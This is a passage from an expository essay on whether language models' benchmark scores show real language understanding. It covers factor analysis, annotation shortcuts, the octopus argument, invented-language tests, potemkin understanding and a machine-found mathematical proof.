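Here *f*₁, *f*₂ and so on are a model's abilities, *L*ᵢ₁ is how much task *i* depends on the first ability, and *e*ᵢ covers whatever is specific to the task. The researcher chooses the number of factors, and the computer finds the values that best fit the correlations.

With this method, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks shared. It had the largest weight on 15 of the 19 tasks and rose with the number of parameters, so Kearns suspects that it was mostly a stand-in for size. Kearns therefore made two changes. Each ability now depends partly on size:

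*f*ₖ = *w*ₖ ln(parameters) + a remainder

Each score *B* is also converted to ln((*B* − *c*) / (1 − *B*)), where *c* is the score from guessing. This stretches the scale near the top, so on a task with two options, a rise from 90% to 95% counts twice as much as a rise from 70% to 75%.

The new model has three main factors, which account for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. Kearns links the first to simple tasks such as counting objects, the second to sarcasm and common-sense judgements about causes, and the third to keeping track of a situation over several steps.

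Three factors are more plausible than one all-purpose ability, but the evidence for them is limited. Converting the scores without adding size produced almost the same three factors (41%, 37% and 14%), so the conversion, rather than the adjustment for size, seems to have broken up the dominant factor. All three factors still rise with size. The model's average error in predicting scores on a task it had not used was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for an earlier method, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (*p* = 0.64). Size doesn't fully explain the correlations between tasks, which averaged 0.64 and were still 0.48 on average after Kearns removed the effect of size on each task.

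Factor analysis also leaves researchers to name the factors. Kearns describes a 2023 study in which Burnell and colleagues named one factor "Comprehension". This factor had large weights on tests of fact recall, common sense and deduction as well as summarisation, and it correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of model size. A reader who saw only the name might take it as evidence that models have a distinct ability to comprehend text.

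### Agreement for the wrong reasons

Tests can agree because they share a method. In Desai and colleagues' regression on reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared score format (coefficient 0.275) predicted agreement better than a shared label (0.138). But nearly all the refusal benchmarks used a language model as judge and none of the reasoning or comprehension benchmarks did, which makes it hard to separate the effect of format from the effect of label. The main exception was a multiple-choice refusal benchmark, whose rankings resembled those of other multiple-choice tests more than those of other refusal tests. We can't use Kearns's data to test the effect of format, because every task was multiple choice.

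A shared shortcut is worse, because it can produce discriminant evidence too. Suppose the word "not" often marks contradictions in two NLI datasets, and some models have learned to use this cue more than others. Those models will score higher on both datasets, so the two sets of scores will correlate. They will correlate less with scores on arithmetic tests, which don't contain the cue. We would expect the same pattern if the NLI tests measured inference. Campbell and Fiske recommend using methods that are as different as possible, but two datasets whose writers followed similar instructions are not very different.

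Correlations also describe only the differences between models. If a shortcut added exactly 20 points to every model's score, the correlations would stay the same, so nobody could detect the shortcut from them.

Experiments can provide evidence of validity that correlations can't. Cronbach and Meehl discuss what happens when teachers coach pupils for an intelligence test. If the pupils' schoolwork improves along with their scores, the higher scores reflect a real change in ability. If only the scores improve, the test is a poor measure of that ability. Fine-tuning is a kind of coaching, and it had the second result for McCoy and colleagues' retrained BERT, whose improvement on HANS didn't carry over to the passive sentences left out of its training.

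## From correct answers to understanding, the arguments and the objections

Someone who decides that a model understands language because it scored 95% on a language test is relying on a short argument:

1. The model answered the questions correctly.
2. Only a system that understands language would have answered them correctly.
3. Therefore the model understands language.

The first premise is a count of correct answers, so it holds as long as the official answers are right. The second is much harder to defend, because a model can score well without understanding if the test has annotation artefacts, if its items have leaked, or if it never required understanding.

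### What follows if the second premise is false

Showing that a model doesn't understand takes more evidence than showing that its score fails to establish understanding. A pupil who copies her answers from a neighbour hasn't shown that she can do the sums, but she may still be able to do them.

Bayes' rule makes the difference exact:

odds after the test = odds before × P(score if it understands) / P(score if it doesn't)

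Suppose someone gives even odds that a model understands, and the model then scores 90% on an NLI test full of cues. If a model that understands would reach that score with probability 0.9, and a model that only follows cues with probability 0.8, the likelihood ratio is 1.125. The probability of understanding rises from 50% to 53%, so the score is almost no evidence of understanding. If the testers removed the cues, so that a cue-following model would reach 90% with a probability of only 0.05, the ratio would be 18 and the probability would rise to 95%. The probability falls only if the result is *less* likely from a model that understands than from one that doesn't, as with BERT's 50% on Niven and Kao's mirrored arguments.

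Critics of benchmarks sometimes fail to separate the two claims. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) warn that people mistake higher scores for real understanding of language, which is the first claim. They also make the second, writing that "no actual language understanding is taking place" when language models do these tasks. In support they cite experiments that removed spurious cues from test data. Such experiments justify the second claim for particular models on particular tasks, but not for language models in general, and some results available at the time suggested otherwise. DIIN's score on SNLI's hard items, for example, is difficult to explain by cues alone. The general claim therefore depends on their other support, a theoretical argument about meaning.

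### The octopus argument

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, define form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or movements of the mouth. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language, which they write as a set of pairs:

*M* ⊆ *E* × *I*

*E* is the set of expressions, and *I* is the set of communicative intents, the purposes people use expressions for. Someone who says "Open the window!", for example, wants a real window opened. Understanding an expression means working out the intent behind it. Bender and Koller use "language model" to mean any system trained only to predict strings of text, so its training data include expressions but no intents.

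"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) illustrates the problem with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

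The octopus handles small talk well. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions. The octopus has never connected "coconut" or "rope" with any object, so it replies "Cool idea, great job!", as B often did to similar messages. A may well be satisfied, but only because A reads a meaning into the reply. Finally, a bear attacks and A asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, but the octopus has nothing useful to say.

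The argument behind the story has three premises:

1. Meaning connects expressions with something outside language.
2. A language model's training data contain only expressions.
3. Nobody can learn a relation from one side of it.

If all three are true, no amount of text will teach a language model meaning, and its benchmark scores are beside the point.

Bender and Koller's argument covers fewer systems than readers often assume. They exempt models trained on NLI or reading comprehension data, because a label such as "entailment" adds information about how two texts relate. The argument therefore does not apply to the fine-tuned BERT models behind the "superhuman" headlines. Bender and Koller also doubted that those models had learned meaning, but they based this doubt on experiments like McCoy and colleagues' HANS test.

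Many current systems also fall outside the scope of the octopus argument. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) warns against confusing a model's original training objective with the system that people use. Some models also process images, and an agent can get feedback from its actions, such as being unable to open a file it has deleted. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues accept in their textbook, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), that this weakens the argument. They add that the feedback mostly reaches the model as more text, and that they know of no test of whether acting in the world changes how a model represents words.

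### Whether text is enough

Objections to the first premise usually hold that much of meaning lies inside language. Van Duijn and colleagues describe the view of Piantadosi and Hill (2022) that a concept gets most of its meaning from its relations to other concepts. Nobody has seen or touched justice or a prime number, but a reader can learn from text how these concepts relate to others.

Borchmann (2025), in *Language Models Model Language*, follows the Polish linguist Witold Mańczak, who defined language as everything that people say and write. On this view, people can define most words with other words but have to take the meaning of a few as self-evident, like the axioms of geometry. Bender and Koller can therefore ask how a model gets the meaning of those few. Borchmann answers that human-like understanding is irrelevant, since nobody expects a calculator to understand "1 + 2" before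 trusting it. This is a good defence of using language models, but it doesn't show what a score on a test of understanding is evidence of.

The slogan "meaning is use", often attributed to Ludwig Wittgenstein, could also be taken to favour language models, because their training text is full of examples of use. Bender and Koller reply that "use" here refers to people conveying their intentions to one another in the world, which is more than a pattern of words in a corpus. But a corpus is also a record of people doing that, even if it leaves out the things they were talking about, and the slogan doesn't settle how much a learner can recover from that record.

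A further objection is that speakers can refer to things they have never encountered. People who have never seen the Andromeda galaxy can still talk about it, because they belong to a community that has used the name for generations. According to van Duijn and colleagues, Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) argue that a model trained on the community's texts may inherit the reference in much the same way.

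The third premise has turned out to be the weakest. In the blog post *To Dissect an Octopus*, the octopus has learned from the messages exactly where every colour word lies on scales from light to dark, warm to cool and vivid to washed out, but it doesn't know what "light" or "warm" look like. It then swims ashore, and A shows it one example of each end of each scale. The octopus can then pick out lavender without ever having been shown anything lavender. Most of what it needed to know about the word came from text, and a few examples from the world supplied the rest.

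Two experiments described by van Duijn and colleagues suggest that text does contain this kind of structure. Abdou and colleagues (2021) found that, in models trained only on text, the internal representations of colour words are arranged much as people perceive the colours. Patel and Pavlick (2022) described a small grid world to GPT-3 in text, with a few examples of direction words such as "left" and "north". The model then used other direction words correctly, even after the researchers rotated the world. It failed when they scrambled which word went with which direction, so it must have been using the relations between the words.

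Some text may even supply the link. Bender and Koller claim that a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub could not learn to run a program, because the code doesn't show what programs do. But programmers also publish tests containing lines such as `assertEquals(f(x), 4)`, which states that the function *f* should return 4 when given *x*. To predict the number in such a line, a model has to work out what *f* does. Bender and Koller respond that a learner could use these lines only if its developers had equipped it to recognise them. *To Dissect an Octopus* answers that a good predictor could learn the pattern on its own.

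The objections leave a more modest claim, that a learner needs some link between words and the world, though the link may be small. This is still a condition on understanding, but it does not prove that a system trained mostly on text must lack understanding.

### Explaining away a pass

Bender and Koller predict that a system trained only on form would fail "a sufficiently sensitive test". They don't specify the test, so a model could pass many tests without contradicting them. *To Dissect an Octopus* therefore treats the octopus as an illustration of what the training data lacks, not as a way to diagnose a particular model.

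"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) tested GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by asking it to complete "Three plus five equals". It gave answers such as "seven" and "ten", and the paper argued that the problem was beyond any pure language model. GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, was also trained to predict text and soon got such sums right.

People can always respond to a system's success on a test by lowering their opinion of the test. Bender and Koller considered programs that learn to translate from separate texts in two languages, without any example translations. They wrote that if these programs became as accurate as ordinary ones, it would perhaps follow that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. In 2015 someone asked Leora Morgenstern, who worked on a test of what pronouns refer to, what it would mean if a statistical system passed. She replied that it would then not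 be "the test we thought it was". Systems later scored over 90% on it, and researchers found artefacts that made it easier than its makers had hoped.

Morgenstern was right that the test was flawed, but that reply becomes an excuse if people give it every time. A sceptic should be able to point to the flaw, as Gururangan and colleagues did when they classified SNLI items without the premises.

In a 2022 survey cited by van Duijn and colleagues, about half of NLP researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. The researchers disagree partly about what "understand" means and partly about facts, which experiments can address.

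### Made-up languages

In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea that language models only reproduce superficial patterns, such as which symbols tend to occur together. They described invented languages to the models in English and gave no examples of correct output. The rules required text that would be very improbable in any natural language, so a model that relied on familiar patterns should have failed to follow them.

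They tested GPT-4o, OLMo, a Llama model and two versions of Qwen, one that reasoned before answering and one that didn't. Each model produced 50 outputs for each of seven tasks, in three groups.

The first group used pairs of letters that are rare in English. In one task the model simply wrote a story. In another the prompt listed the rare pairs but asked for an ordinary English story, and in a third it presented the same pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in that language. The table gives the median share of letter pairs in the output that were on the list, for the three models whose output the researchers had cleaned of extra text:

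| Model | Ordinary story | English story, rare pairs listed | Story in the new language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0.2% | 56.6% |
| OLMo | 0% | 0.6% | 70.7% |
| Qwen (reasons first) | 0% | 2.1% | 62.9% |

If models merely echoed unusual symbols from the prompt, the last two columns should be similar. The researchers acknowledge that the two prompts also differed in other ways.

In the second group, models had to add an irrelevant verb after each verb and mark it with "-qw". When also told that the two verbs should be unrelated in meaning, every model chose less similar pairs. This result is harder to explain by patterns of symbols, because neighbouring verbs in ordinary text usually fit together.

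The third group involved translating between two invented systems. In one task, "-qw" marked the past tense in the first system and the future in the second, and about 15 such rules applied at once. All the models' answers were closer to the correct one than random strings were. A harder version had about 17 rules, and its correct answers shared no characters with the prompt. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the reasoning version of Qwen had a median similarity of 0.65 to the correct answer, GPT-4o had 0.06, and OLMo and Llama had 0. Qwen occasionally got the translation exactly right.

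Zimmerman and colleagues searched eight large training collections for 19 strings from their prompts and answers. They found only one, in unrelated contexts, so the models had almost certainly not memorised the tasks. They conclude that the models formed abstractions based on the meaning of the instructions. They describe this as proof that such abstraction exists, not as evidence of human-like understanding.

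The results are good evidence against the crude view that a model only learns which symbols go together. They are weaker evidence against Bender and Koller's argument, because a rule that turns "-qw" into "-jx" only relates one form to another. A sufficiently clever version of the octopus in their thought experiment could follow it without ever seeing the things the words refer to. The results were also weakest for the Llama model, which is closest to the kind their argument is about because it was the only one of the five that came close to being trained on text prediction alone. In the story tasks, it did not use rare pairs in the new language reliably more often than when the prompt merely listed them.

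Zimmerman and colleagues also use their results to warn about benchmarks. GPT-4 had scored 95.3% on HellaSwag and Llama-3-70B 85.6% on SQuAD, yet models of this generation struggled with the invented languages. The researchers think the most likely reason is that at least some benchmarks don't measure the abilities they are named after. They may be right, but a person who understood every instruction could also lose track of 17 rules in one sentence, so a low score on such a demanding task is poor evidence about what easier tests measure.

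### Potemkin understanding

Many benchmarks use questions from exams written for people. A student who passes a good exam in game theory has probably understood the subject, so it is natural to draw the same conclusion about a model that passes. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain when that conclusion is justified.

Exams work because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Suppose people who misunderstand haiku make one of only two mistakes. Some think the middle line has eight syllables instead of seven, and others accept any three short lines. An examiner can then use a single poem of 5, 8 and 5 syllables to find out who understands, because only those who know the rule will reject it.

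In the paper's notation, *X* is the set of all texts relevant to a concept. An interpretation *f* gives each text the value 1 if it is a valid case of the concept and 0 if not. The correct interpretation is *f*\*, and *F*ₕ is the set of interpretations that people might have. A keystone set *S* is a smallest set of texts for which the following holds:

if *f* is in *F*ₕ and *f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *f*\*

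In the haiku example, the poem with the extra syllable is a keystone set. A model might pass the exam by rejecting that poem but still have the wrong concept, because it also rejects every correct haiku about machines, a mistake no person would make. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the legendary villages that were only façades.

The formal result is that keystone questions are a valid test for models if models misinterpret concepts only in ways that people do, even if they don't make every mistake that people make. The test fails when a model misinterprets a concept in a way that people don't and still answers the keystone questions correctly.

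In the paper's main example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When it had to write text in that scheme, it chose words that didn't rhyme, but when asked, it recognised that they didn't. In an invented verse, the first three lines might end in "stone", "rain" and "alone". Someone who can explain the scheme and hear that "cold" doesn't rhyme with "rain" knows enough not to end the fourth line with "cold".

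To find out how common such failures were, Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. They then had to decide whether examples fitted the concept, write new examples, and edit existing ones. The table gives the share of wrong answers on concepts that the model had defined correctly:

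| Model | Classifying | Writing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.5% | 39% | 52% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.5% | 23% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 26.5% | 38% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27% | 41% | 43% |
| Llama 3.3 | 28.5% | 43% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.5% | 38% | 36% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 62% | 52% |
| All seven | 27.5% | 40% | 40% |

The paper's classification figures are twice the actual error rates, at 0.55 overall. Guessing gets half of these questions wrong, so the researchers doubled the error rate to make guessing score 1. This is a legitimate way to show how close a model is to guessing, but a reader could easily take 0.55 to mean that models were wrong more than half the time.

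A larger problem is that a correct definition doesn't prove understanding in people either. Students memorise definitions for exams and then can't apply them. The researchers partly concede this, accepting that we might not trust a student who recites the quadratic formula until the student has used it a few times. So in a further analysis, they tested a model on ten examples only after it had also classified several others correctly, and this helped only a little. But their standard for success was strict. If it required all ten answers to be right, a model with 90% accuracy on each would meet it only 35% of the time.

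The study also lacks a human comparison. The researchers argue from examples that people who understood the concepts would not make such mistakes. This is plausible for the rhymes but less so for the psychology questions, some of which asked whether posts on a Reddit forum showed a particular bias. We don't know how often people who can define a concept misapply it, so we can't tell how much of the 27.5% or 40% is specific to models.

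A second experiment tested whether models contradict themselves. The researchers asked a model for an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked the same model in a separate conversation whether its answer was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself 32% of the time, but o3-mini, which reasons before answering, did so only 1.5% of the time. The paper doubles these figures too. In a third experiment, models wrote new questions on topics from MMLU, answered them, and graded the answers. The grade differed from the expected one in 31% of cases overall and 33% for o3-mini. Mancoridis and colleagues call the result a lower bound because each mismatch reveals at least one mistake by the model. That reasoning supports the 31% but not the doubled figure of 62%, which is no longer a count of mistakes. Some of the mistakes may also be ordinary slips on hard questions.

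All these models date from early 2025 or before, so the rates are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. Van Duijn and colleagues' textbook, published in October 2026, still cites the original study for this kind of failure. The formal argument doesn't depend on the rates. Anyone who gives a model a human exam assumes that its mistakes resemble human mistakes, and needs some reason to think so.

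### Competence, performance and underclaiming

Under the definition of potemkin understanding, a model lacks a concept if *f* differs from *f*\* on a single text, even if the difference is only a slip. Hardly anyone would count as understanding rhyme by this standard, because people make occasional mistakes too.

Cognitive scientists deal with slips by distinguishing competence, an underlying ability, from performance, what someone does on a particular occasion. The linguist Noam Chomsky drew this distinction in 1965. According to van Duijn and colleagues, Firestone (2020) argues that comparisons between people and machines should respect it. A child may fail a test about other people's beliefs because the question is confusingly worded. A model trained only to predict text may be unable to answer in the required format, yet still give the right continuation a higher probability than the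 wrong one.

People and models are also often tested under different conditions. Lampinen (2024) points out that people in experiments may get instructions, practice trials and attention checks, while models get only the question. GPT-5.2 did much worse on CLADDER when it had to answer without reasoning first, so that score alone would have underestimated what the model could do.

This defence is as easy to abuse as the claim that a test was flawed, because anyone can attribute any failure to performance. The explanation is convincing only if removing the obstacle makes the failure go away, and van Duijn and colleagues describe some cases where it does and some where it doesn't. Models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often can't produce "B is A". For example, they may name a celebrity's parent but fail to name the celebrity when given the parent. When the facts are in the prompt,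 however, models reverse them easily, so they evidently understand that the relation works both ways, and the fault lies in how training stores facts.

The second case looks more like a lack of competence. GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the hidden message was a likely English sentence and 13% of the time when it was an unlikely one, even though the decoding method is the same for both. Reasoning models do much better, but the probability of the message still affects their accuracy.

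Critics who ignore the distinction make the opposite mistake to the headline writers and understate what models can do. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021), by Sam Bowman, who helped make GLUE and SuperGLUE, gives reasons for caution in reporting how NLP systems fail. The prediction that no pure language model could add three and five is a clear example of underclaiming. Citing BERT's failures on HANS as a fact about today's language models would be another, because current models did well on newly written NLI items without the familiar cues.

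*Six misconceptions about large language models* treats "models think like humans" and "models have no understanding at all" as versions of the same error. It recommends asking which concrete tasks a system can perform reliably. This is sensible advice for most users, but *Language Models Understand Us, Poorly* (2022) argues that reliable behaviour, though useful, doesn't explain what produces understanding.

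### A proof that nobody had written

The strongest evidence against memory-based explanations comes from problems that nobody had solved. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. According to OpenAI's "Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding" (October 2026), the models found the proof on October 18, and a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, was ready the next day. The result also settles, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture about how little room is needed to turn a needle. Mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only in 2025.

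The proof makes the first premise of the argument for understanding about as secure as it can be. The checker rejects a proof with even one invalid step, and there is no official answer that might be wrong or judge who might be lenient.

It also supports the second premise, at least for mathematics. The models can't have memorised the proof or seen it in a leaked test, because it didn't exist. They also had no short list of answers to choose from using a cue like "never". Luck doesn't explain the result either, because if a proof had 1,000 steps and only ten options at each, there would be 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, far too many to try. The models may well have searched through many attempts, but something must have directed them towards promising steps. Many mathematicians would call the ability to recognise a promising step part of understanding a problem.

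One proof is enough to show that a machine can do this, just as one program that matches verbs to distant subjects would refute the theory that no program could. To know how often the models succeed, we also need to know how many other problems they attempted and failed.

The proof does little to support the further inference from mathematics to everyday language. The relational view of meaning is most plausible for mathematics, because definitions fix what a mathematical statement means. A defender of the octopus argument could accept the proof and still doubt that the same system knows what a coconut is.

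People also leave much of what they mean unsaid in everyday speech. If a manager's only praise for a colleague is that she is always on time, most listeners will conclude that the manager doesn't think much of her work. Van Duijn and colleagues report that language models often draw such conclusions correctly too. But no definition determines the right reading, so Lean can't check it, and the reading may change if the colleague used to be late every day. A model's skill in proving theorems about waves doesn't show whether it will notice that change.
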